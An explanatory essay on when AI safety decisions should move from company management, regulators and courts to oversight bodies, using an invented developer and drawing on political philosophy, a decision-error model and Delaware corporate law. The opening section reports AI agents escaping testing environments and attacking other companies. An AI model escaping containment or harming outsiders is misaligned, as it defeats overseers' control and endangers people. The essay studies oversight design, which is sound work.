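# When AI oversight bodies may take safety decisions out of ordinary institutional channels

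## Ordinary channels, oversight bodies, and what displacement means

An AI oversight body is a board, committee, trust, task force, auditor or review panel that a company or government sets up specially to examine or decide questions of AI safety. Usually the question is whether a particular system is safe enough to train, release or keep running. The ordinary channel for a decision is whichever institution would make it if no such body existed, whether company management and directors, a regulator, a legislature or a court. Displacement is the transfer of all or part of a decision from its ordinary channel to the oversight body.

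Most of these bodies deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They drew much more attention in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, escaped testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That September, six technology chief executives signed an accord with President Donald Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

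### One release through the ordinary channels

Larch is an invented company based in California. It has trained a frontier model, Larch 4, and plans to sell access to it from March. In testing, the model found and exploited several software flaws with little human help. The product team thinks the planned safeguards are good enough for launch. The safety team wants two more months of tests.

In a company like this, the safety team typically recommends and somebody else decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results for each covered release and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which, in the framework's word,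 cannot "filibuster". Under those rules, the Larch safety team can only request its two months, and the chief executive can refuse.

She also controls the people who do the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). By August 2026, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, after a model neared the critical threshold for cyber capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The 2025 text is therefore a good guide to what such rules look like, but a less certain guide to what OpenAI does now.

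Management does not always want to launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to employee use to outside release, and names GPT‑6.1 Astra as a model the company held back to meet its own standards. Larch's chief executive could also hold back a model on her own authority.

The directors above her can question her, order the extra tests, reverse her decision or, in the end, replace her. OpenAI's framework likewise lets the board reverse a decision and require a different course. How willing the directors are to give up two months of revenue depends partly on their legal duties. Directors of an ordinary company answer mainly to its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation, which is also for-profit, must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, so they would have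 stronger legal grounds for waiting. Either way, a board gets most of its information about a model from management.

Regulators have limited say before March. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish frameworks on how they manage safety incidents and assess catastrophic risk. According to Jefferson Public Radio, catastrophic risk means 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general enforces California's AI laws, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), so Larch could face a case if it failed to publish or report. None of these duties requires Larch to wait for permission. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance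 Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy this law and the European Union's code of practice, OpenAI itself still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

California also cannot order an immediate halt once Larch 4 is on sale. A state agency proposed this power in November 2026, but the legislature would have to enact it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

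The federal position is less clear. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. They say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If that is right, Larch might feel obliged to consult Washington before March even without a licensing statute.

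Courts act late because somebody must first bring a case, which is much easier after somebody has been hurt. The parents of a California teenager who killed himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT sued OpenAI for wrongful death (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most*). A similar suit against Larch could end in damages, and the prospect might make the chief executive more careful in February, but the suit would not put the question of the March launch before a judge.

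Legislators write rules for every release, summon executives and issue subpoenas, but they rarely decide on a single product. They can also give a regulator a power it lacks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes a bill, introduced by Representative Ted Lieu in July 2026, that would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems that a company already offers to others. Legislators also disagree among themselves about displacement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026.

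So until release, nearly all the formal power to stop Larch 4 lies inside Larch. After release, the company can still add safeguards, cut off customers or withdraw the model, because it sells access and keeps the model on machines it controls. If it had published the model's weights, the numerical values that determine how the model behaves, copies would stay in circulation even if someone ordered the model withdrawn.

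### Two families of oversight body

Companies create some oversight bodies themselves. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of its nonprofit board, can require safety measures and halt releases. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose members of the company's board. Meta's Oversight Board rules on the company's decisions about users' posts. It doesn't review model releases, but its rulings show what a company can agree to be bound by. Companies also hire outsiders to review incidents.

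Governments commission other oversight bodies. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars for advice on governing generative AI, and their working group produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The US Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced in October 2026, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). California has passed SB 813, a law on independent verification organizations (IVOs). These are private bodies that a state recognizes to test AI developers or models against safety standards. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

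Some bodies belong partly to both families. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, has set frontier developers a deadline of 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The companies hire these auditors, but they do so because of the task force.

Whoever creates the body has to settle its remit and its trigger. The remit is the written statement of what the body may examine and decide, and the trigger is the event or evidence that lets it use its power. Suppose Larch sets up a safety panel of five outsiders. Its remit might cover the risk that customers use a model for cyberattacks, and its trigger might be a test score above a set level. If Larch 4 scores just below that level, the panel cannot act, even if its members are worried. A body can also begin without much of a remit. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*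 pointed out that when Trump announced the Force, he had not said what powers it would have.

### How much of the decision moves

Displacement comes in degrees. The table lists them for Larch's panel, assuming that the panel sides with the safety team and the chief executive wants to launch in March.

| Degree | What the panel may do | What happens to Larch 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion that nobody has to follow | The chief executive reads the advice and launches in March |
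| Compel a public response | Make the decision-maker answer its advice in public | She can still launch in March, but must publish her reasons for refusing the extra tests |
| Delay | Hold the action back for a set time or until a condition is met | The launch moves to May, and then she decides |
| Veto | Stop an action that another decision-maker has approved, without the power to approve it alone | The model stays unreleased until both she and the panel agree |
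| Decide alone | Approve or refuse, with no decision left to the ordinary channel | The panel sets the date and conditions, and she carries them out |
| Decide with no later review | The same, with nobody able to reverse it | Directors, regulators and courts that think the panel wrong can do nothing about its ruling |

Substitution, in which a panel decides alone, takes more power from the company than a veto does. The only mistake a panel with a veto can impose on the company is stopping a model that was safe enough. It can't force a reluctant chief executive to release one. A panel that decides alone can do that too, so the company loses its own power to hold back a release.

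The strength of a power to delay depends on how long the delay can last and who decides when it ends. A power to delay a decision for two months is modest. A power to delay it "until the safeguards are adequate" is close to a veto if the panel judges what is adequate, and close to advice if management does.

Oversight bodies often combine different degrees of displacement. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an essay by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, explains that the Board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta while its wider recommendations do not. When Meta took down an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities, the Board overturned the decision and Meta restored the video. A committee of the Board tracks how Meta responds to the recommendations and publishes an assessment, which puts some public pressure on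 the company to follow them.

Decisions with no later review seem to be rare, at least on paper. Even under the emergency halt that the California agency proposed, the developer could go to court, although the order would take effect first.

### Moving one function and leaving the rest

Different institutions can also hold different parts of a safety decision: testing the model, approving it, stopping it, and investigating when things go wrong. Larch could hand the testing of Larch 4 to an outside laboratory and keep everything else.

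Under two federal proposals, the MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, independent verification organizations would test models and the government would hold the power to block them, according to Hashim and colleagues. A third federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with backers in both parties, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Under California's November proposal, according to UA.News, licensed private organizations would test models, state officials could order a halt, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order, and courts would hear challenges. An arrangement that gives a public function, such as testing, to a body outside government is a private delegation.

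Handing over testing may matter more than handing over any other function, because whoever runs the tests largely determines what evidence reaches the person who can stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, for instance, company leadership briefs the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can stop a launch, but much of its evidence comes through management.

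### Power, legitimacy and accountability

People arguing about oversight bodies tend to treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether Larch's panel has legal power, which depends on whether some bylaw, contract or statute would make its veto binding if the chief executive ignored it. Lawyers can usually answer that question.

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others have reason to accept. It differs from people's belief that a body has that right. The public might wrongly trust Larch's panel because its members are famous, or distrust a panel that deserves trust. Even a powerful body can face doubts about its legitimacy. Meta chose many of the Oversight Board's first members and remains the only contributor to the trust that funds it, as Just Security's author concedes, so someone whose post the Board has ruled on could fairly ask why these people get to decide.

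Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences, and every part of that is necessary. If Larch's panel publishes its reasons but nobody can remove its members or overturn its rulings, it is transparent but not accountable. A panel is also always accountable to someone in particular. If Larch's directors can dismiss the panel, it is accountable to them, which does little for the people whose software the model might attack.

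California's working group shows that a body can have a fair claim to legitimacy without having power or being fully accountable. Its claim as an adviser was fair because an elected governor had asked for its work, its report named the authors, and it published a draft in March 2025 and took outside comments before the final version in June. It had no power over any developer, and Bommasani and colleagues did not argue for or against a particular bill. It was not fully accountable because, although critics could fault its advice, the group had no office to lose and made no rulings that anyone could overturn.

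## Reasons for taking a safety decision out of the ordinary channel

Before March, almost nobody outside Larch can stop the launch of Larch 4. That alone doesn't justify giving a panel some of the chief executive's power, since somebody has to have the last word and she may use it well. Anyone who wants to move the decision to an oversight body has to show what goes wrong when the ordinary channel decides, and why the oversight body would do better. The usual arguments concern conflicts of interest, scarce expertise or secret evidence, speed, gaps in jurisdiction, and the need to commit in advance against later temptation. These arguments don't all apply to the same institution. For example, a legislature's slowness is no reason to take a decision away from a chief executive who can make it in an afternoon.

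### Conflict of interest

Two more months of tests would cost Larch revenue and might cost its chief executive her bonus, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people with no stake in the company. These incentives can affect her judgment even if she is honest, because safety tests often give ambiguous results and someone who wants to launch will tend to find them reassuring.

A government that relies on an AI model may not want to hear that the model is unsafe. A Just Security essay cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's model in operations in Venezuela and Iran. As a remedy, the essay proposes several kinds of bodies independent of both companies and states, including oversight boards, academic laboratories and councils of users.

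But a panel has interests too. Its members may favor whoever appoints and pays them, especially if they hope for another term. Even a panel with no stake in Larch's revenue may be too cautious, because the public will blame it for a dangerous release but hardly notice if it withholds a useful model. Critics can also propose milder remedies, such as changing how the company pays its executives or making it liable for the damage.

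Some of this can be fixed. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) ask for funding that the company cannot revoke and for members with fixed, staggered terms whom the company can remove only for cause. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they are recommending something close to their own institution. These protections deal with pay and appointment but do nothing about excess caution, which is tolerable only if an unsafe release is much worse than a needless halt. A conflict of interest disqualifies the person who has it but doesn't show that anyone else is qualified, so it is a better argument for a veto than for letting the panel decide alone.

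### Scarce expertise and secret evidence

Few people can tell whether a model that found several software flaws in a test could break into a real hospital network. Most judges and legislators can't, and probably most of Larch's directors can't either. Some of the evidence also has to stay secret, because a full account of how the model broke in would help attackers. A legislature can't debate that evidence in public, but a small body of specialists can review it privately. Companies already use such bodies. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* cites a review committee at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, that played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

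Expertise is a good reason to consult someone, but it is less obviously a reason to obey them. A regulator could hire the same experts. *Authority and Expertise* also argues that an expert's directives lose their value if people find it no easier to identify and follow them reliably than to judge the matter themselves. If two laboratories disagree about Larch 4, the directors may need the knowledge they lack to choose between them. In *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani discusses the condition that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate before they are justified in following it. Secrecy makes this harder, because outsiders who cannot see the evidence have little basis for such beliefs.

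A specialist body may also have few specialists. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, had 25 staff at the end of 2023 and identified only one as a technologist. According to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, the chair is its only full-time member, and vacancies have often stopped it from operating. It has issued eight public reports and four follow-up assessments.

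Outsiders can judge a body's record without seeing its files by checking whether models it cleared later caused harm, and whether a second set of testers with the same access reached the same result. But a body that rules on a handful of releases a year builds up a record slowly. Expertise is therefore a strong reason to have a new body do the testing, but a weaker reason to give it binding power from the first day.

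### Speed

Yoshino and Lemos say that legislators are still writing rules for one generation of technology when companies are already working on another. They call the mismatch structural and expect it to persist even under good laws. They build on an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who also thinks that legislation is essential but slow and that company self-governance is weaker but more nimble.

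This argument is an odd fit for Larch 4, because no legislature was going to decide in February whether the model should launch in March. One person was going to decide, and she could do so faster than any panel. Oversight bodies also often gain speed by skipping public notice, outside comment and written reasons, which would help people accept their decisions.

Speed matters more for revising rules than for deciding on a single release. A panel could change the test score that triggers a review within weeks of learning that the test was poor, while amending a statute might take years. The need for speed also supports a temporary hold, because Larch could still release the model after a two-month delay but could not recall published weights. This argument supports a power that lapses once a slower institution has had time to act. Emergency orders to halt a running model raise a harder version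 of the same argument.

### No authority with jurisdiction

Sometimes no ordinary channel exists. In *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who co-chair Meta's Oversight Board, describe the period before the board existed, when Facebook alone decided what billions of people could post. Today, 95% of Facebook's users live outside the United States. Larch 4 raises a similar problem because criminals could use it against a hospital in Brazil, and Brazil's government has no say in the March launch.

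That doesn't mean Larch's panel should have one. If no government has authority over everyone the model might affect, neither do five people chosen by a Californian company. Legislators may also leave a gap in the law deliberately, as they may have done by not including a permission requirement in SB 53.

However, the panel needs power only over Larch to stop a launch, not worldwide authority, and Larch can grant that power. Larch can't grant a right to accept risks on behalf of Brazilians, because it never had one. The jurisdiction argument therefore supports a body that restrains the company, but gives almost no support to one that gives permission. Yoshino and Lemos would draw members from many regions and have them apply outside standards, such as international human rights law. Broad membership would help the panel notice harms that Californians might miss. Human rights law is probably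 less helpful for questions like how large a chance of a cyberattack is acceptable.

### Commitment against later temptation

Suppose Larch's directors agree in January that no model above a certain test score will launch without two extra months of testing. In late February a rival launches a similar model. The directors now have a strong reason to find an exception to their own rule.

A company that controls its own safety rules can change them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its published rules for managing the risks of more capable models. According to Just Security, Anthropic removed a pledge to delay deployment until adequate safeguards were in place from the 2026 version. If an outside body had held a veto over changes to that pledge, Anthropic would have had to persuade that body before removing it.

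Rules written in January can be bad, and a company may drop one because it has learned something. Binding a company to its rules blocks good revisions as well as convenient ones, and outsiders often can't tell them apart. This is a serious objection to fixing the rule itself, but it is less serious if Larch lets the panel grant exceptions. The rule can then change without the people under pressure judging whether their own excuse is good enough. How firmly a company can bind itself in this way depends on corporate law.

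The commitment argument is unusual among the five because it doesn't require the panel to know more than management, only to be less tempted than management in March.

### Are companies trying to forestall regulation?

A more cynical explanation for company-created bodies is that companies set them up to avoid legislation. Meta's history gives this some support. Yoshino and Lemos say that Meta launched the Oversight Board in response to several crises, and Aswad and colleagues note that the company was facing privacy scandals and allegations of involvement in human rights abuses. A company in that position has an obvious interest in looking well governed. Just Security lists the Board's origin inside the company as one of the Board's flaws.

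The timing doesn't prove why a company created an oversight body, and the body can be useful whatever the reason. A binding veto would stop Larch 4 even if Larch had granted it for publicity. The possible effect on legislation is a more serious worry, because legislators may drop a bill if they think a company is already handling the problem. That hasn't obviously happened in California, where Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee already existed when Governor Newsom signed SB 53. But it's impossible to know whether a stricter law would have passed without them.

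In July 2026, Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported that no company besides Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board. This is weak evidence against the cynical view, since more companies should want an independent board if it were a cheap way to hold off regulators. But an internal committee may do the same job for less money.

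Yoshino and Lemos themselves call legislation necessary, with oversight bodies working alongside it. A company that agreed would support laws on the matters its panel handles, and would accept that such a law, once passed, takes precedence over the panel. So Larch's lobbying would probably reveal more about its intentions than the panel's charter would.

### Raz: doing better by obeying

Each of the five arguments claims that a safety decision would come out better if someone deferred to an oversight body. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based his theory of authority on this kind of claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes his normal justification thesis, which holds that one person normally has authority over another if the second would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the first person's directives as binding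 than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

Raz also holds that directives should rest on reasons the subject already has (the dependence thesis), and that a directive replaces those reasons in her deliberation, so she doesn't weigh it against them (the preemption thesis). In late February, Larch's chief executive was much like the people Raz has in mind, who know that their knowledge is limited, that bias may affect their judgment and that their resolve may be weak.

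She has reasons to obey the law, to keep Larch in business and to avoid giving criminals a dangerous tool. Suppose that over many launches she would act on these reasons better by following the panel on cyber risk than by assessing the test results herself. The panel then passes Raz's test, but only for her and only on cyber risk. When it rejects a launch, she shouldn't weigh its view against the lost revenue.

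If the panel may consider only cyber risk, its ruling can replace her estimate of the danger, but it doesn't reflect all her reasons, because the panel hasn't weighed that danger against what customers would gain from the model. Either the panel must consider the benefits too, or someone must decide beforehand how much danger is too much.

Raz also counts the ability to coordinate people as a major source of legitimacy. This could matter more for AI than any difference in expertise. Larch and its rivals might each be willing to wait two months if the others waited too. A body with power over all of them could make that possible even if its members understood the models no better than the companies did, but a panel with power over Larch alone could not.

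The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that doing better by following someone doesn't make that person an authority. In the encyclopedia's example, a client may earn more by following her financial adviser, but the adviser has no standing to demand that she does. Similarly, Larch's chief executive might be foolish to ignore an excellent testing firm and still not owe it obedience. Raz answers that someone can have a duty to comply even if no one has a right to demand it. His defenders can add that some decisions are more important to make yourself than to make well, and that a client's investment decisions may be among them. That exception applies poorly to a model release, because the worst consequences fall on other people.

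These other people pose the difficulty for Raz's thesis here, because it concerns the person who receives a directive. When the panel says no, that person is Larch's chief executive. When a panel with sole power says yes, the people with most at stake are those whose systems the model might attack. Nobody has directed them to do anything, but they have become less safe, and Raz's thesis does little to explain why they should accept that. Even for ordinary politics, *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate, and Raz acknowledged in *The Problem of Authority* that many readers had found his account implausible.

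### Estlund: being right and being boss

The political philosopher David Estlund asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. The exchange discussed, among other ideas, a panel of economic experts with a power of review, which is similar to Larch's case.

Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which are better, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. He argues that it would do so only under a principle such as "whoever knows best may make the laws and enforce them". Under that principle, Catholics would have the right to rule everyone else if their doctrines were true, and few people outside the Church would accept even that conditional claim. Estlund proposes instead that a claim to expertise justifies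 authority only if it is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken but excluding the crazy and the vicious.

Expert panels have trouble passing this test because political decisions are usually moral decisions too. Estlund argues that a citizen could reasonably suspect highly educated people of sharing a bias that nobody has yet thought to check for. He doesn't say the bias exists, but he thinks reasonable suspicion is enough to defeat their claim to rule. A citizen could suspect the same of AI testers, especially if many had worked for the same few companies. Testers may know how often a test misses a dangerous flaw, but they have no special knowledge of how many useful products it is worth delaying to prevent one serious cyberattack.

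Estlund still treats what makes someone boss as a serious question that sometimes has a good answer (*On Bosses*, Cato Unbound, 2006). One answer is consent. As Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's agreement, and the doctor's skill is only a reason to agree. Larch can agree in much the same way by writing the panel's veto into its bylaws. If the chief executive then asks what makes the panel boss, the members can point to the bylaw.

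A government that imposes a panel on Larch can't rely on the company's consent. Estlund's model for such cases is a jury trial. A proper verdict binds the jailer even when the jury got it wrong, partly because trials tend to reach correct verdicts and partly because people with very different views can agree that they do. Both parts are necessary. A coin flip would be perfectly fair, but nobody would feel bound by it. A panel might therefore bind Larch even when it stopped a safe model, if it had heard Larch's product and safety teams, tested their evidence and given reasons, and if lawmakers had set it up in a way that reasonable people could accept.

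Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and he suspected that the test of general acceptability was close to a circular defence of democracy. Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections to rule by the knowledgeable, if sound, would also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement.

Mulligan's complaint has some force when applied to Larch, because the chief executive does no better on Estlund's test than the panel does. No wide range of reasonable people ever agreed that she should decide which cyber risks they run.

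The difference between a veto and substitution matters most here. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses a reply to Estlund by the philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. This is an argument for taking power away from some people, and it need not give experts the right to rule. A veto similarly takes away the chief executive's ability to expose outsiders to a risk on her own judgment, without giving that ability to anyone else. Substitution gives it to the panel, whose members then need an answer to Estlund's question that would satisfy the people they may endanger, and a bylaw doesn't provide one.

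### Two checks in a row

Legitimacy aside, Larch might want to know which arrangement makes the fewest serious mistakes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares ways of organizing people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In what it calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two reviewers in a row accept it. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can accept a project, and one that the first reviewer rejects goes to the other.

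Sah and Stiglitz (1985), an earlier version of the paper, gives the algebra. If each of two reviewers independently accepts a certain kind of project with probability *p*, a hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). For example, if each reviewer accepts 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, the hierarchy accepts 81% of the good projects and 4% of the bad, while the polyarchy accepts 99% of the good and 36% of the bad.

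Both arrangements treat a project the same way when the reviewers agree, so the choice depends entirely on projects with mixed reviews. Let *a* be the share of good projects, *G* the gain from a good one and *L* the loss from a bad one, and let the reviewers accept good and bad projects with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. The hierarchy does better when

(1 − *a*) × *L* × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) > *a* × *G* × *p*₁(1 − *p*₁),

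that is, when projects with mixed reviews lose money on average.

A panel with a veto turns Larch into a hierarchy, because the launch needs two approvals. If a developer could instead take a rejected model to another auditor and launch with that auditor's approval, it would have a polyarchy. Both arrangements use the same number of auditors, but the polyarchy lets dangerous models through far more often.

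### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. One model in ten is unsafe. Larch's management passes 20% of unsafe models and blocks 5% of safe ones. The panel is more cautious, passing 10% of unsafe models and blocking 15% of safe ones. An unsafe release counts as a loss of 50 units and a wrongful halt as a loss of 1.

Out of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe. Management alone releases 20 of the unsafe models and halts 45 of the safe ones. The total loss is 20 × 50 + 45 = 1,045, or 1.045 per decision. The table gives the same calculation for the other arrangements.

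| Who decides | Unsafe releases per 1,000 models | Wrongful halts per 1,000 models | Expected loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 20 | 45 | 1.045 |
| Panel alone | 10 | 135 | 0.635 |
| Management, with an independent panel veto | 2 | 173 | 0.273 |
| Management, with a panel veto and wholly overlapping errors | 10 | 135 | 0.635 |
| Either one may release | 28 | 7 | 1.407 |

The independent veto prevents the most unsafe releases by a wide margin, but it also halts the largest number of safe models. Compared with management alone, it prevents 18 unsafe releases and adds about 128 wrongful halts, or roughly 7 for each unsafe release prevented. The veto is therefore worth having if an unsafe release does more harm than about 7 wrongful halts. Someone who thinks an unsafe release is only as harmful as 3 wrongful halts should oppose the veto, even if they agree about every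 error rate.

Giving the panel sole power would be a mistake here, even though its errors do less harm than management's, because management catches 8 of the 10 unsafe models that the panel would pass. With these error rates and independent errors, the panel alone is never the best arrangement, however harmful an unsafe release is. If an unsafe release does more harm than about 7 wrongful halts, Larch should require both approvals. Between about 5 and 7, management should decide alone, and below about 5, approval from either side should be enough. Evidence that the panel is better than management therefore supports giving the panel a veto, but replacing management needs a further argument. One might exist if management kept holding back safe models that people badly needed, since a veto can't correct that.

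The independent veto does so well because the panel and management make different mistakes. If their errors overlapped completely, management would also pass every unsafe model that the panel passes, and the panel would also block every safe model that management blocks. The loss would then rise back to 0.635, the same as for the panel alone. With half as much overlap, it would be about 0.454.

Shared evidence can do more damage than that. Suppose management passes 20 unsafe models because Larch's tests never triggered the dangerous behaviour. A panel that sees only those test results will probably pass the same 20. If it still blocks 15% of safe models, the loss is between 1.135 and 1.173, which is worse than having no panel. So it matters who runs the tests. A committee like OpenAI's, which gets much of its evidence through management, needs another source to catch what management missed.

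### What the model leaves out

The example assumes that management behaves the same with or without a panel. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers in a hierarchy apply looser standards than reviewers in a polyarchy, partly because the first reviewer knows that someone will check again. In the extreme case, Larch's management would approve everything and leave the reviewing to the panel, and the loss would rise from 0.273 to 0.635. It could rise further if management also reduced testing, because the panel would have less evidence to review.

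Letting reviewers adjust their standards can reverse a result. Sah and Stiglitz found that with fixed standards, a larger share of bad projects favours the hierarchy. But when reviewers chose their own standards, and good and bad projects had equal and opposite payoffs, the polyarchy did better if fewer than half the projects were good. Larch's payoffs are far from equal, so this doesn't overturn the example, but it suggests caution about any conclusion that depends on error rates staying the same after the company changes who decides.

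Reviews also take money and time. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the gains from more extensive evaluation against its costs. The Larch example leaves out the cost of a panel's review and treats a halt as final. In practice, the panel might ask for two more months and then agree, which would make many wrongful halts less harmful. But a halt at Larch prevents less harm if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the following week.

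It can also become unclear who is responsible. Sah and Stiglitz mention the complaint that collective decisions make it hard to reward or punish individual bureaucrats. If Larch 4 goes wrong after two approvals, the chief executive can blame the panel, and the panel can blame the evidence she gave it.

Almost everything depends on the figure of 50. It has to account for the worst plausible cyberattack as well as the likely ones, and the single unit for a wrongful halt has to account for whatever the public loses when a safe and useful model stays unreleased. Testing can improve the estimates of how often each side errs, but it can't settle how many wrongful halts are worth accepting to prevent one unsafe release. Larch's engineers, its panel and the hospital in Brazil might reasonably give different answers to that question.

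## How a company can bind itself to an oversight body

Suppose Larch's directors accept the case for a veto and want to give one to a panel of five outsiders. If the chief executive later ignores the panel, company law will largely determine whether the veto can be enforced. For most large American companies, wherever their offices are, that means Delaware law, and this example assumes that Larch is incorporated there too.

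### Where Delaware law puts the decision

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware *General Corporation Law*, a company's directors manage its business or direct others who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation, usually called its charter, provides otherwise. Larch's chief executive decides on launches because the directors let her.

The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains the business judgment rule, under which courts generally defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. If Larch's board studied the test results before deciding whether to launch, a stockholder would probably lose a suit claiming that the launch was reckless or that a two-month delay was wasteful.

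The board can pass a resolution asking the panel for advice. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care, which gives directors a reason to seek the panel's opinion. But it also protects reliance on Larch's own officers, so it gives directors little reason to prefer the panel's opinion to management's.

A board committee can do much more, because Section 141(c) lets it exercise nearly all the board's powers, but not those over bylaws or certain matters that need a stockholder vote. Every member must be a director, so Larch's five outsiders would have to join the board first. The directors who set up the committee could also normally abolish it by another vote.

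Bylaws, a company's internal rules, are a poor place to put a veto held by outsiders. Section 141(a) allows exceptions in the charter and doesn't mention bylaws, so a court might refuse to enforce the veto. Stockholders can also amend bylaws, and so can directors in most companies.

The charter is safer than a board resolution because it is harder to change. Section 141(a) expressly allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to other people, so Larch's charter could forbid the release of any model above a certain test score without the panel's consent. To remove that clause, the directors would have to propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the shares would have to approve it. Both groups might still do so to get the revenue from Larch 4.

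Larch could instead create a special class of shares. Under section 141(d), a charter can let one class elect particular directors, and can give some directors more votes than others. Under section 141(k), only that class can remove its directors without cause. Delaware law also gives a class its own vote on charter amendments that would damage its special rights, so whoever holds the shares can usually block an attempt to abolish them.

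A trust can hold the shares instead of a founder, who could use them for personal advantage. The trustees must use the shares for the purpose written into the trust. The trust agreement needs as much scrutiny as the charter, because it may let someone replace the trustees or dissolve the trust.

The law on contracts is more complicated. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters v. Moelis* (2024), the investment bank Moelis & Company had agreed to get its founder's consent before almost any important board decision. Vice Chancellor Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery held that such an arrangement belonged in the charter. He again objected to agreements outside the charter that take away much of a board's authority in a second case, which concerned a contract that investors had arranged before taking a company public.

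Delaware's legislature responded within months with section 122(18), which allows a company to give stockholders such rights by contract. The state's Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* judgment in January 2026 because the stockholder had sued too late. Under the new section, Larch could probably promise an investor that it would not release certain models without the panel's consent. But Larch and the investor could agree to cancel the promise, and the hospital in Brazil could not sue to stop them.

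| Device | What it could give Larch's panel | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A right to advise | The directors |
| Board committee | Most board powers, if every member is a director | Normally the directors |
| Bylaw | Procedures, or a veto of doubtful validity | Stockholders, and usually the directors |
| Charter clause | A binding veto | The directors and a majority of the shares, acting together |
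| Special share class | Seats on the board | The same people, usually with the consent of the class |
| Trust that holds the special shares | Board seats, with trustees who must serve a stated purpose | Anyone with that power under the trust agreement |
| Contract with a stockholder | A veto over specified actions | The parties to the contract |

Someone can undo each of these devices, so it matters whether the people with that power would also want the launch.

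### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic combines a charter clause, a special share and a trust. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argues that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the costs it imposes on them, but the general public can't. The company expects AI to create unusually large costs and benefits for the public.

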